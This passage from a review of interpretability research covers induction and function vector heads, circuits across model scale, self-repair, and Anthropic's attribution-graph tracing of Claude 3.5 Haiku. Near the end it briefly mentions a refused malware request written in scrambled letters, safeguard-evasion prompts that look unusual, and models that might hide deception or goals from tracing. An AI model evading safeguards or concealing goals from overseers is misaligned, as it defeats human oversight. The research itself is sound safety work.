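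This is a plausible explanation of Crosbie and Shutova's findings, since their ablations had no such control. Their attention-blocking experiment does not rule it out either. In the letter tasks, they blocked attention to the example labels, among other tokens, but a head that identifies the task would probably need to attend to those labels too. However, Yin and Steinhardt did not repeat the test on Llama-3-8B or InternLM2-20B, the models that produced the conflicting results.

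A negligible effect from removing a group of heads also doesn't show that the heads are unimportant, because their effects may cancel out. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, asked small Pythia models to infer a hidden rule for labelling pairs of digits, such as "A if the sum is more than 7". Some of the heads that responded to the examples supported the correct label, and others suppressed it. In one model, removing the supporting heads reduced the log-probability advantage of the correct label by 0.25 nats, and removing the suppressing heads increased it by 0.29. Removing both groups barely changed it.

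Wang studied candidate function vector heads, so it's unclear whether induction heads also offset each other in this way. If they do, some might matter individually even though removing them as a group has little effect. But the group would still not explain why the model succeeds at few-shot tasks, because its contributions would cancel out.

### Why the measures give different answers

Yin and Steinhardt attributed their disagreement with earlier work mainly to the choice of measure. When they measured the token-loss difference in models above 345 million parameters, the ranking reversed, and removing induction heads did more damage than removing function vector heads. This gap shrank as models grew.

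Subtracting the loss at one position from the loss at another can hide damage that affects both equally. Suppose a model's loss is 3.0 nats at token 50 and 2.6 at token 500, a difference of 0.4. If removing some heads raises both losses by 0.2, the model predicts worse at both positions, but the difference is still 0.4. If removing other heads raises the loss by 0.05 at token 50 and 0.15 at token 500, the difference falls to 0.3, even though the loss rises less at both positions than in the first case.

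In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) applied Yin and Steinhardt's ablations to newly trained models with 3 billion parameters. They confirmed that few-shot performance depends more on function vector heads and the token-loss difference more on induction heads. When they plotted the damage at each position in the text, the effect of removing function vector heads was roughly constant beyond the first few tokens, while the effect of removing induction heads grew as the text went on. In the conventionally trained model, function vector heads remained more important even for predicting late tokens. The token-loss difference still gave more weight to induction heads because it measures only the change between early and late positions.

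Model size also contributes to the disagreement. In the 70-million-parameter model, removing induction heads or function vector heads affected few-shot accuracy about equally, so someone studying only models of that size would have little reason to distinguish them. Yin and Steinhardt found very low function vector scores in that model and suggested that it may be too small to develop function vector heads. Size does not fully explain the low scores, though, since they also found them in Llama 2 7B, possibly because of its architecture.

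The two teams' results for small models still differ when both use the same measure, the token-loss difference. Yin and Steinhardt found that removing induction heads from their smallest models affected this measure no more than removing random heads did. Olsson and colleagues had reported strong causal evidence that induction heads contribute to in-context learning in small models, including those with MLPs. The teams used different models and different ablations, so it's hard to say which explains the discrepancy.

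### How function vector heads develop

Yin and Steinhardt also tracked individual heads across eight checkpoints in the training of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vector heads around step 16,000. Many heads that ended up as strong function vector heads had high induction scores early in training, which fell as their function vector scores rose. None of the final induction heads had previously been a function vector head.

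Pythia models train on about 300 billion tokens, so these steps correspond to roughly 2 billion and 34 billion tokens. Olsson and colleagues saw the token-loss difference jump at about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens and then stay flat. If other models develop on a similar schedule, function vector heads form long after the jump, when the token-loss difference is no longer changing. By contrast, few-shot accuracy in the Pythia models began to improve at about the time induction heads appeared and continued to rise gradually through the rest of training.

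Yin and Steinhardt offered two conjectures to explain this. One is that models first learn induction as a simple way to use context, and some heads later replace it with a more effective one. This conjecture fits the one-way transition and the small effect of removing induction heads from fully trained models, but it does not explain why some function vector heads never had high induction scores.

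The other conjecture is that these heads combine induction with another mechanism. A head's induction score would then fall because its attention is divided among more functions, even though it still performs induction. This would explain why induction scores and function vector scores are correlated. But removing heads with high function vector scores and low induction scores substantially damages few-shot learning, and these heads should matter little if few-shot learning depended on the combination.

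To test the first conjecture, researchers could suppress induction heads during training and see whether function vector heads still form. Yin and Steinhardt left this test to future work. If the conjecture is right, induction heads would help explain how a model acquires few-shot learning, even though they contribute little to it after training.

### Induction over concepts

Yin and Steinhardt selected induction heads by their attention to repeated random tokens, so their result is little evidence about heads that perform a similar operation on larger units. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* presents evidence for such heads in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers looked for heads that raise the probability of tokens beyond the next one. If a model is about to copy "waxwing", which the tokenizer splits into "w", "ax" and "wing", a token-level head raises the probability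 of "w". A head that copies the whole concept should also already raise the probability of the following token, "ax". The heads that did this best were mostly different from the best token copiers, and they tended to attend to the end of a word instead of its first token.

Ablating the two kinds of heads had different effects. In Llama 2 7B, removing token-level heads destroyed the ability to copy random tokens, but the model could still translate words and give synonyms. Removing concept heads had the opposite effect. With only one kind removed, the model could still copy English words, presumably because either kind is enough for that task. With 32 token-level heads removed, it paraphrased sentences that it would otherwise have repeated exactly. The difference between the two kinds was less clear in Pythia 6.9B.

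Concept heads look like the "fuzzy" induction heads that Olsson and colleagues had conjectured, except that literal and conceptual copying mostly happen in different heads. They differ from function vector heads. When the researchers transferred the output of concept heads from a Spanish–Italian translation prompt to a Japanese–Chinese one, the model gave the Spanish prompt's word in Chinese. When they did the same with function vector heads, the model translated the original word into a different language. Concept heads therefore supply the content, while function vector heads specify what to do with it. The division isn't perfect, as the strongest concept head in both Llama models is also the strongest function vector head.

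*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) describes attention heads that resemble induction heads but copy an operation from earlier examples instead of a token. When every sum in the prompt is one too high, as in "2 + 2 = 5", these heads add the operation "+1" to the residual stream. The researchers found them in models of 7 and 8 billion parameters and report that they are entirely separate from function vector heads.

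Even ordinary induction heads rely on other parts of the network. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes "context matching" heads that help identify which set of token-to-token transitions applies. Removing these heads made the models' predictions worse and made the induction heads attend less accurately. Removing random heads harmed the predictions much less.

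### What survives of the original claim

In small attention-only models, the causal evidence still supports the view that induction heads produce most of the token-loss difference. In larger models, they also contribute to this difference and matter more than function vector heads, but that does not show that they account for most of it. The controlled ablations count against the claim that induction heads explain few-shot accuracy in models above 1 billion parameters, at least if "induction heads" means heads that copy tokens. It is still plausible that induction-like operations on concepts and functions produce much of in-context learning. Testing this would require researchers to identify the heads involved separately, because the test on random tokens does not reliably find them.

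A circuit can appear in every model and still not be responsible for the behaviour credited to it. Induction heads appeared during training just as models became better at using context, but this timing did not establish how much the heads contributed to few-shot accuracy in the finished models.

That contribution can also vary between models of the same depth. Kapl and colleagues trained three 36-layer models on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order. One was conventional, one started with four layers and grew by duplicating blocks of layers, and one ran some of its layers twice. In the model that grew, ten of the twelve strongest induction heads descended from two heads in the original four layers.

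When the researchers removed larger fractions of induction heads, few-shot performance fell further in the grown and looped models than in the conventional one, so the importance of these heads depended on how the developers had built the model's depth. Function vector heads still mattered more than induction heads in all three models.

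## What happens to a circuit as the model grows

A larger model has more layers and heads than a smaller one and starts training from different random weights, so its circuits form from scratch and are not enlarged copies of the smaller model's. Researchers who study small models hope that something about a circuit still carries over. Most direct tests of this date from 2023 and 2024 and used models that are old by 2026 standards. Their results depend on which property of the circuit is tested and how it is measured.

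### What counts as the same circuit

In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott imagines that a researcher finds two heads in layer 4 of the smallest Pythia model that connect adjectives to the nouns they describe, and asks what this would show about other models. The head numbers will not match in another model, but Trott distinguishes five ways its heads might still correspond to these two. For example, they might be at the same relative depth, or removing them might cause similar errors.

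According to him, induction heads correspond across models in function, position, development and their relations to other components, and he knew of no study of where they lie in weight space. He treats their relation to previous-token heads as true by definition. That fits the mechanism Elhage and colleagues traced, but the behavioural test researchers use in large models doesn't check for this relation.

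Trott accepts that similarity of function is the only kind strictly necessary for two circuits to count as alike. He compares this to evolution, where different systems often achieve the same goal in different ways. But he argues that the other kinds of similarity strengthen the case that two circuits are alike, and that differences between the circuits are informative if researchers can relate them to differences between the models.

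In his experiment on previous-token heads, which found more regularity in timing than in position, he scored each head h by the average attention it pays from a token to the one before:

R_h = (1/(n − 1)) · Σ A_h(i, i−1), summed over positions i from 2 to n

He then plotted the highest score in each training run at 16 points in training. The curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between runs of the same model size and 0.95 between runs of different sizes. Larger models developed the heads slightly earlier and faster, and their best heads scored higher. In the 14-million-parameter model, which has only six layers, the heads tended to form in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others.

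Any two curves that start low, rise once and level off will correlate strongly, so the shared timing of the rise is better evidence than the correlations. Trott also measured only where the heads attend, not whether they have the same effect on the models' predictions, so the experiment provides little evidence about function, the one kind of correspondence he considers necessary.

### Different heads, the same algorithm

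For evidence about function, researchers have relied heavily on a circuit that completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". Kevin Wang and colleagues traced it in GPT-2 small in 2022. The task is called indirect object identification, and the circuit performs it in three steps:

1. Duplicate-token heads and induction heads detect that "John" has occurred before.
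2. S-inhibition heads (S for the subject, John) pass this information to the end of the sentence, where it reduces the attention that later heads pay to "John".
3. Name-mover heads therefore attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges, Hanna and colleagues followed this circuit and three others through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The other three tasks were choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, making a verb agree with its subject, and completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. At each checkpoint, they used gradients to estimate how much each connection between components mattered, and kept the smallest set that preserved 80% of the model's performance.

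The heads in these circuits changed during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Late in training, the model's main successor head, which continues sequences such as Thursday to Friday, lost this function just as another head acquired it. Performance on the tasks stayed roughly constant, so other heads must have made up for the loss.

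To find out whether the algorithm had also changed, they tested each step of the indirect-object circuit separately:

importance of a step = (effect of ablating the heads that should supply it) / (effect of ablating every component that could supply it)

Once the circuit had formed, these scores stayed stable for the rest of training in every model from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The scores were above 70% for the heads that write the answer and generally above 50% elsewhere. At a score of 50%, other components account for half of a step's measured effect, so the three-step description is more like an outline of the computation than a full account.

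Unlike the larger models, the 160-million-parameter model did not use duplicate-token heads. Copy-suppression heads, which lower the probability of words already in the text, hurt performance in GPT-2 small but helped in Pythia by suppressing the wrong name. Larger models also tended to have circuits with more components, and the correlation between circuit size and model size was 0.6 to 0.9, depending on the task. A diagram from a small model can therefore suggest which steps to look for in a larger one, but not which heads carry them out or how many there are.

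The choice of tasks limits how far this result generalizes. All but the smallest model ended training with about the same performance on these tasks, so a larger model would have gained little by replacing the small model's algorithm. Few-shot accuracy does improve with size, and for few-shot tasks function vector heads come to matter more than induction heads. Tigges and colleagues thought it very possible that harder tasks, which allow a wider range of algorithms, would show different trends. They traced the algorithm for only one of their four tasks, in one family of models with the same architecture and training data.

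### Backups and self-repair

When researchers ablate a component to learn what it contributes, the rest of the network can compensate for the loss. Kevin Wang and colleagues had already found this backup behaviour in GPT-2 small when *The Hydra Effect* (2023) described it for whole layers. After researchers ablated one layer of attention heads, a later layer appeared to take over its function. As a result, a component's direct contribution to the output and the damage from removing it correlated much less than one would expect.

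Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for single heads on ordinary text. A head's direct effect is what it adds to the logit of the correct next token without help from later components. If nothing compensates for its removal, the logit should fall by that amount. They therefore defined:

self-repair = Δlogit − Δ(direct effect)

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.3, which is called self-repair. "Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" found self-repair for many heads in later layers, across several model families and sizes. The compensation was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. On some tokens it exceeded the loss, so the model did better without the head.

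Some of the compensation needs no backup component at all. Before a transformer computes its final scores, it divides the residual stream by a factor S proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head that points in the same direction as the rest of the stream shortens it. S then falls to a smaller value, S′, which magnifies everything that remains:

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · Δ(direct effect)

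Suppose the correct token's logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is +0.2 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. A 2% change in the scale hid almost two fifths of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimated that this rescaling might account for 30% of self-repair. They also closely examined one head on the tokens where it mattered most. Zeroing the head's output reduced S on all of these tokens, and replacing it with the head's output from unrelated text reduced S on 91% of them.

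Because of self-repair, a component may matter even if ablating it has little effect. This may complicate Yin and Steinhardt's finding that few-shot accuracy barely depends on induction heads, although any backups in those models did not compensate for the loss of function vector heads. Researchers first found self-repair in a model with 117 million parameters, so it is not unique to large models. They can reduce the problem by measuring direct effects, which requires no ablation, and by removing groups of heads that might replace one another.

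### Multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, tried the same methods on Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind model about 600 times the size of GPT-2 small, with 70 billion parameters, 80 layers and 5,120 heads. They studied how it answers multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark covering subjects from school biology to accounting.

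The smaller versions of Chinchilla could not reliably pick the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question. With five worked examples in the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter model chose the right letter 68% of the time, but the versions with 1 and 7 billion parameters scored 25% and 26%, about the same as guessing. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 32% when the researchers compared the probabilities of the answer texts instead of the letters, so it had some of the knowledge but could not connect an answer to its label. Nobody could have found this circuit by studying the smaller versions. The researchers cautioned that the ability may appear late because multiple-choice questions are rare in the training data, rather than because the task is hard for a network to learn.

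The logits are a sum over components, so the researchers could calculate every component's direct contribution from a single forward pass. 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLP layers), less than 1% of Chinchilla's heads and MLP layers combined, accounted for 80% of the positive contributions to the correct letter. As a causal check, the researchers patched the activations of all 45 from one question into a run on another. The model then mostly gave the letter that was correct for the first question.

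The attention patterns also showed that the heads near the output attended to the labels themselves. This suggested that the model was not using something like induction, where it would store each label with the text of its answer and then look up the right text. The researchers concluded that "content gatherer" heads bring information from the correct answer's text to the end of the prompt, and "correct letter" heads then use it to find the matching label and copy the letter. They also found some much less general heads, such as ones that mostly attend to one particular letter whichever answer is right.

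The researchers had more difficulty determining what information the correct letter heads use. They found that they could compress the heads' queries and keys to three dimensions without harming performance on the benchmark, and guessed that these dimensions represent "Nth item in a list". They tested this by changing the prompts. The compressed heads worked equally well with different punctuation between the answers, but when random capitals replaced A, B, C and D, the compressed heads recovered only a third to a half of the loss. The heads therefore seem to represent both an item's place in the list and the identity of those four letters. The researchers wrote pseudocode for the heads, but said that its variable names were correct only to a first approximation.

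The two components with the largest direct contributions had much smaller effects when the researchers patched them individually, and they had no satisfying explanation for this. They guessed that later parts of the model might tone down overconfident predictions. They also did not trace most of the model's earlier parts. Because they treated each MLP layer as a single unit, they could not see what its neurons were doing. Later work on features tries to solve this problem.

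The researchers located important components in Chinchilla despite its size. Those components were hard to interpret, but it is not clear that size was the reason, since Redwood Research had already found the simple account of induction incomplete in a two-layer model. The Chinchilla study is better evidence that circuits can be found in large models than that they can be explained. Even the evidence for finding them comes from a task with a one-letter answer, and the work took a great deal of manual effort.

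### Prompts with a second repeated name

Researchers usually find a circuit using one kind of prompt, and the circuit may explain the model's behaviour only on prompts of that kind. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) tests this on the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small.

In the usual summary, the circuit identifies the names in the sentence, discards the repeated one and outputs the other. This method should fail if both names are repeated, as when "Mary was happy" comes between the two halves of the sentence about the store. Yet GPT-2 small still ranked "Mary" above the other name about 89% of the time. A longer version also added "Mary sat on a bench", so that the correct name occurred more often than the wrong one. The table shows the average logit difference between the two names (correct minus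 wrong).

| Prompt | Full model | Original circuit alone | Circuit found on that prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual sentence | 3.48 | 3.12 | 3.12 |
| "Mary" twice before the answer | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| "Mary" three times before the answer | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The original circuit alone outperformed the full model on the altered prompts, but this was an artefact of the test. To isolate a circuit, researchers replace the activity on all other paths with averages. In the original circuit, only the second "John" has a path to the duplicate-token heads, because no other word had much effect there on the usual sentences. Averaging therefore kept the repetition of "Mary" from reaching those heads, so the circuit could suppress only "John". In the full model, both repetitions reach them and compete.

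Nainani and colleagues then traced circuits for the altered prompts from scratch. They found the same 26 components and all 110 original connections, plus 10 or 20 new connections from the repetitions of "Mary". These circuits reproduced about 77% of the full model's advantage for the correct name, compared with 90% for the original circuit on the original prompts.

The researchers took this as evidence that circuits generalise surprisingly well. That seems right for the heads, which stayed the same, but the published description of the algorithm was incomplete. It doesn't specify which name to suppress when both recur, so it did not predict what the model would do. The researchers found part of the answer in a previous-token head in layer 2, which usually favours whichever name came first, and left the rest to future work. In Pythia, by contrast, the algorithm had stayed the same while heads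 changed. Someone who checks only the heads or only the algorithm could therefore easily overestimate how much of an explanation carries over. The altered prompts were also still short sentences about two people.

### Scores that depend on the ablation

Comparing circuits across models also requires a reliable measure of how much of the behaviour each circuit explains. For the indirect-object circuit, the usual measure is the share of the model's logit advantage for the correct name that survives when researchers ablate everything else:

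faithfulness = (circuit's logit for the correct name − its logit for the wrong one) / (the same difference in the full model)

Kevin Wang and colleagues reported a faithfulness score of 87% for their circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, showed that apparently minor choices of method can change this score a lot. When they ablated individual connections instead of whole components, the median score rose well above 100%, even though this version best matched the original hypothesis. Replacing activations with those from another prompt tended to give lower scores than replacing them with averages. Ablating at every word, instead of only at those outside the proposed circuit, also lowered the score. The seven earlier circuit studies they compared had each used a different combination of these choices.

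The score also depends on whether we average across prompts before or after dividing the circuit's logit advantage by the full model's. Suppose the model's advantage is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 2. Averaging first gives 2.5 / 2.5, or 100%. Dividing first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. The original study averaged first, which gave lower scores on its data than dividing first. Scores also varied widely between prompts, with some in the tens of thousands of percent, so a circuit could match the model on average but not on many particular sentences.

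Different ablations can define different tasks, and Miller and colleagues did not conclude that one kind is correct. If researchers replace activations with averages over sentences that all require a name, the information that a name should come next survives, so they find the circuit that chooses between names. If they set activations to zero, that information is lost, and the circuit also has to include whatever makes the model output a name.

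Miller and colleagues illustrated this with tiny transformers compiled from known programs, whose true algorithm is therefore known. Earlier researchers had concluded that three automated methods failed to recover the whole circuit. But the circuit they used as the correct answer included a connection that carried only word positions. Zeroing this connection affects the model's output, but replacing its value with the one from another input does not, because the positions are the same in both. The automated methods used replacement, and when Miller and colleagues defined the correct circuit in the same way, all three recovered it perfectly.

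A finding that circuits grow with model size is therefore meaningful only if the researchers used the same ablation throughout, as Tigges and colleagues did. A different ablation might still have given different sizes. The strictest available test, causal scrubbing, is impractical to use everywhere because it considers every path through the network separately, and the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. Even if each layer offered only two routes, through it or past it, a 12-layer model would have 4,096 paths and an 80-layer model about 10²⁴.

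### Whether architecture matters more than size

*Architecture, Not Scale*, a May 2026 preprint by Sohan Venkatesh, disputes the expectation that circuits spread out as models grow and argues that the design of the attention layers matters more than size. In conventional multi-head attention, every head has its own query, key and value matrices. In grouped-query attention, which developers adopted to make models cheaper to run, several heads share one set of keys and values. Each layer of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, for example, has 28 query heads and 4 key-value heads, so 7 query heads share each key-value head.

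Venkatesh compared three Pythia models, which use the conventional design, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use the grouped one. He removed heads one after another, in order of importance, and counted how many removals it took to do 80% of the possible damage. All three models in a family could answer his factual questions, such as naming the capital of France.

| Model | Induction | Indirect object | Facts |
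|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | no circuit found | 5 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 22 | 2 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 28 | 3 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6 | 1 | 1 |

If this pattern held in general, it would be good news for interpretability, since Venkatesh notes that most frontier models already share keys and values in this way. The figures are evidence against a simple rule that larger models have more diffuse circuits. Pythia's indirect-object circuit took fewer removals at 6.9 billion parameters than at 160 million, and Qwen2.5's induction circuit took six at both 1.5 billion and 7 billion.

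The comparison between architectures is weaker, partly because a "head" may not mean the same thing in each. Venkatesh explains that removing one key-value head disables its whole group of query heads. Six removals in Qwen2.5-7B could therefore disable up to 42 query heads, more than the 28 in Pythia-6.9B. If the six removals were all from different groups, they would cover 5% of Qwen's 112 key-value heads, while Pythia's 28 are less than 3% of its 1,024 heads. Some of the six may belong to the same group, which would make the Qwen2.5 circuit more concentrated. So the raw counts don't show which model has the more compact circuit.

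The results for names and facts could also reflect general damage to the model instead of the loss of a specific circuit. In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the decisive heads for both tasks are in layer 0, the first layer. Disabling attention there reduced Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on facts to 1.7%. Heads in that layer read only the token embeddings, and almost everything later in the network may need their output. Venkatesh's control ablations did not cause general damage, but they removed heads from other layers, so they don't rule it out for layer 0. Measuring the damage on unrelated text would be a better check.

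Removing the top head made Qwen2.5-1.5B prefer the wrong name. General damage could have caused this preference, rather than just making the model indifferent, because the wrong name occurs twice and a damaged model that simply repeats frequent words would choose it too. The induction results avoid this problem because the high-scoring induction heads in the larger Qwen2.5 models are in the middle and later layers.

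Some of the preprint's figures are also puzzling. It reports no working induction circuit in Pythia-160M, although Tigges and colleagues had found induction heads there. Its measurements show a head in that model placing 67% of its attention on the position that induction requires, yet the model's predictions were much worse than chance. This suggests a problem with the prompts or the scoring. For facts in Qwen2.5-0.5B, the text gives both one and eight as the number of removals needed.

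None of the models has more than 7 billion parameters, and the two families differ in training data, tokenizer and training procedure as well as attention. Venkatesh acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effects of these differences. That would require training matched models with and without grouped-query attention and counting the removals in comparable units.

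## Tracing circuits of features in production models

Lieberum and colleagues could not see what happened inside Chinchilla's MLP layers. In March 2025, Anthropic published two papers on a method that breaks such layers into features and traces how those features affect one another. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model. The method produces an attribution graph, which shows the features active on one prompt and their direct effects on each other and on the predicted token.

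### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

The best-known auxiliary network for recovering features is the sparse autoencoder. For a residual-stream vector x, it computes:

z = ReLU((x − b) · W_enc)

x̂ = z · W_dec + b

The list z has one entry for each feature, and ReLU sets negative entries to zero. Each row of W_dec is a direction in the model's activations. Training pushes x̂ towards x and penalises active features, so that each vector is reconstructed from only a few directions. Researchers interpret a feature by reading the passages on which it is most active.

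A sparse autoencoder describes what the residual stream contains at one point, but not how an MLP layer turned one state into the next. A transcoder also has an encoder and a decoder, but it learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, so each of its features stands for a step in the computation.

Ameisen and colleagues used a variant, the cross-layer transcoder, whose features read from one layer and can write to the output of that MLP layer and every later one. With x_ℓ for the stream at layer ℓ and y_ℓ for the output of the MLP there:

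z_ℓ = JumpReLU(x_ℓ · W_enc,ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = Σ_k z_k · W_dec,k→ℓ, summed over layers k from 1 to ℓ

JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves larger ones unchanged. Training minimises:

Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ_ℓ − y_ℓ‖² + λ · Σ_ℓ Σ_i tanh(c · ‖W_dec,i‖ · z_ℓ,i)

The squared term is the reconstruction error. The tanh term rises with a feature's activation and then levels off, so it roughly counts the active features. λ sets how heavily training penalises them. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on a typical token. Its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%.

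Cross-layer transcoders make the graphs simpler because each feature can write to many layers at once. Models often amplify the same information layer after layer, and ordinary transcoders show this as a chain of near-identical features. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders produced a path of seven Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer version used only features in layer 1. However, features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforced each other in the longer graph, and the shorter graph omits this interaction, even if it happens in the original model.

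### Building a graph for one prompt

The researchers build a replacement model by substituting a transcoder's predictions for the outputs of the MLP layers. They tested a replacement for an 18-layer research model, using prompts that the original model completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence. With 10 million features, the replacement's most likely token matched the original's on half of these prompts.

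That is too low to explain a particular answer reliably, so the researchers build a corrected version for each prompt. They run the original model, record the difference between the transcoder's output and the real one at every layer and position, and add these errors back as constants. They also freeze the attention weights and the factors that rescale the stream at their values from the original run. The corrected version reproduces the original output exactly, but only because the added errors make up for what the transcoder misses.

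Freezing makes the direct effects between features linear. A head with fixed attention weights only computes a weighted sum, so the effect of a source feature s on a target feature t is:

E_s→t = z_s · w_s→t

w_s→t = Σ_ℓ d_s,ℓ · J_ℓ · e_tᵀ

Here d_s,ℓ is the vector that s writes at layer ℓ, e_t is the direction that t reads, and the sum covers the layers between them. The matrix J_ℓ carries a vector from the source's position to the target's through the residual stream and the frozen heads. If both features are at the same position and no head is involved, J_ℓ is the identity matrix and each term is a dot product. For example, a "Dallas" feature with an activation of 5 and a weight of 0.4 onto a "Texas" feature adds 2 to the "Texas" feature's input. That input is the sum of the effects of all sources.

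Even a short prompt can produce millions of these effects. To prune the graph, the researchers take absolute values and scale the inputs of each node to sum to one, which gives a matrix A. They then add up paths of every length:

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Pruning the graph to the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output typically leaves 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the edges. For one prompt that asked for an acronym, 55 nodes remained. The graph's completeness score, which measures how much of the important nodes' input comes from known features, was 0.70. Keeping 236 nodes would have raised the score to 0.87 but made the graph about four times as large.

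The researchers next label the features and group related ones into "supernodes". In another acronym prompt, which included the name "National Digital Analytics Group", three features responded to the word "digital" in different contexts. Only the word's initial D mattered for the acronym, so the researchers grouped the three into one supernode. Such groupings depend on judgement, and none of the automated methods they tried could replace it.

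The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. The researchers test it by steering features in the original model and comparing the effects with the graph's predictions. To suppress a feature, they usually set it to a negative multiple of its normal activation, since setting it to zero often changes the output too little. They suspect this happens because the features capture only part of the mechanism and the rest keeps working.

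### Dallas, Texas and Austin

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model completed it with "Austin". The model could have reached this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital, or it could have memorised a direct association between Dallas and Austin.

In the graph, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, and "capital" features activated "say a capital" features. Both paths led to "say Austin". The graph also contained direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin".

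Suppressing each group had roughly the effect the graph predicted. When the researchers suppressed "Dallas", the "Texas" features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model gave answers that were not capitals.

They then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a matching set of "California" features. In the Dallas prompt, they suppressed "Texas" and activated "California", and the model answered "Sacramento". If it had relied only on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin, this swap should not have produced the capital of California. The experiment resembles activation patching between prompts about two states, but neither prompt names a state, so the researchers were changing an intermediate step. When they swapped in places that are not US states, they sometimes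 had to activate the new features more strongly.

The researchers fixed their labels and groups before they measured any effects, which made it harder to fit the explanation to the results. But some of the agreement between the explanation and the results is automatic, because the procedure holds the outputs of early MLP layers at values computed in advance. Under that constraint, suppressing a feature almost necessarily lowers the features it directly feeds. Changes in the model's answer, such as the Sacramento result, are better evidence.

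### How much the graphs explain

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from these successes, and even those cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The Dallas example therefore shows that a production model can reason in two steps internally, but not how often it does.

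Tracing circuits is also slow. A trained person can often see the key mechanisms in a graph within ten minutes and the overall picture in one to two hours, but checks take more time. Anthropic similarly estimated a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words. Each graph explains one token, so at one to two hours per graph, tracing every token of a 2,000-token reply would take 2,000 to 4,000 hours. Researchers would not need to trace every token, but they would have to know which ones to choose.

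Error terms also limit the method. They feed into other nodes but have no inputs of their own, so any path traced back to one ends there. Ameisen and colleagues tried to trace why Claude refused a request for malware written with scrambled letters. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so they could not find out what had triggered the refusal. The transcoder's training data probably contained little text of this kind. Attempts to get around a model's safeguards often look unusual too, so the method may fail on some of the prompts that matter most for safety.

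The researchers made the same changes to both models and compared the results. One layer later, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. In a separate test on 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature. The graphs are therefore a reasonable guide to what affects what, but are less reliable for long chains of causes.

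Larger dictionaries reduce the reconstruction error but tend to contain narrower features. The researchers wrote 12 prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. The features also became less general as the transcoder grew. The same mechanism may therefore involve different features on different prompts, which makes it hard to tell whether a circuit is general. The graphs also omit inactive features. Familiar names suppress Claude 3.5 Haiku's "can't answer" features, which are active by default, so a graph of a confident wrong answer would not show them unless researchers already knew to include them.

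Lindsey and colleagues wrote that if the method found no deception or hidden goals in a model, this would be only very modest evidence that the model was safe, because the method might easily have missed the relevant computation.

### What carried over from small models

Much of the method comes from the work on two-layer models. Every component adds to the residual stream, so researchers can break an effect into a sum over paths. Elhage and colleagues also treated attention patterns as fixed while studying what heads copy. Researchers still use ablation and patching, but now apply them to features.

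Researchers now analyse features instead of heads and whole MLP layers, and they study a single prompt where earlier researchers used a set of similar prompts to define a task. They also rarely test whole explanations. Redwood Research reported that the simple account of induction recovered 35% of the loss gap, but Ameisen and colleagues deliberately gave no such score for their simplified diagrams. These diagrams leave out parts that the model needs but researchers find uninteresting, such as features that only indicate that the prompt is about arithmetic. Steering can confirm particular steps in a diagram, but it does not show how much of the behaviour those steps explain.

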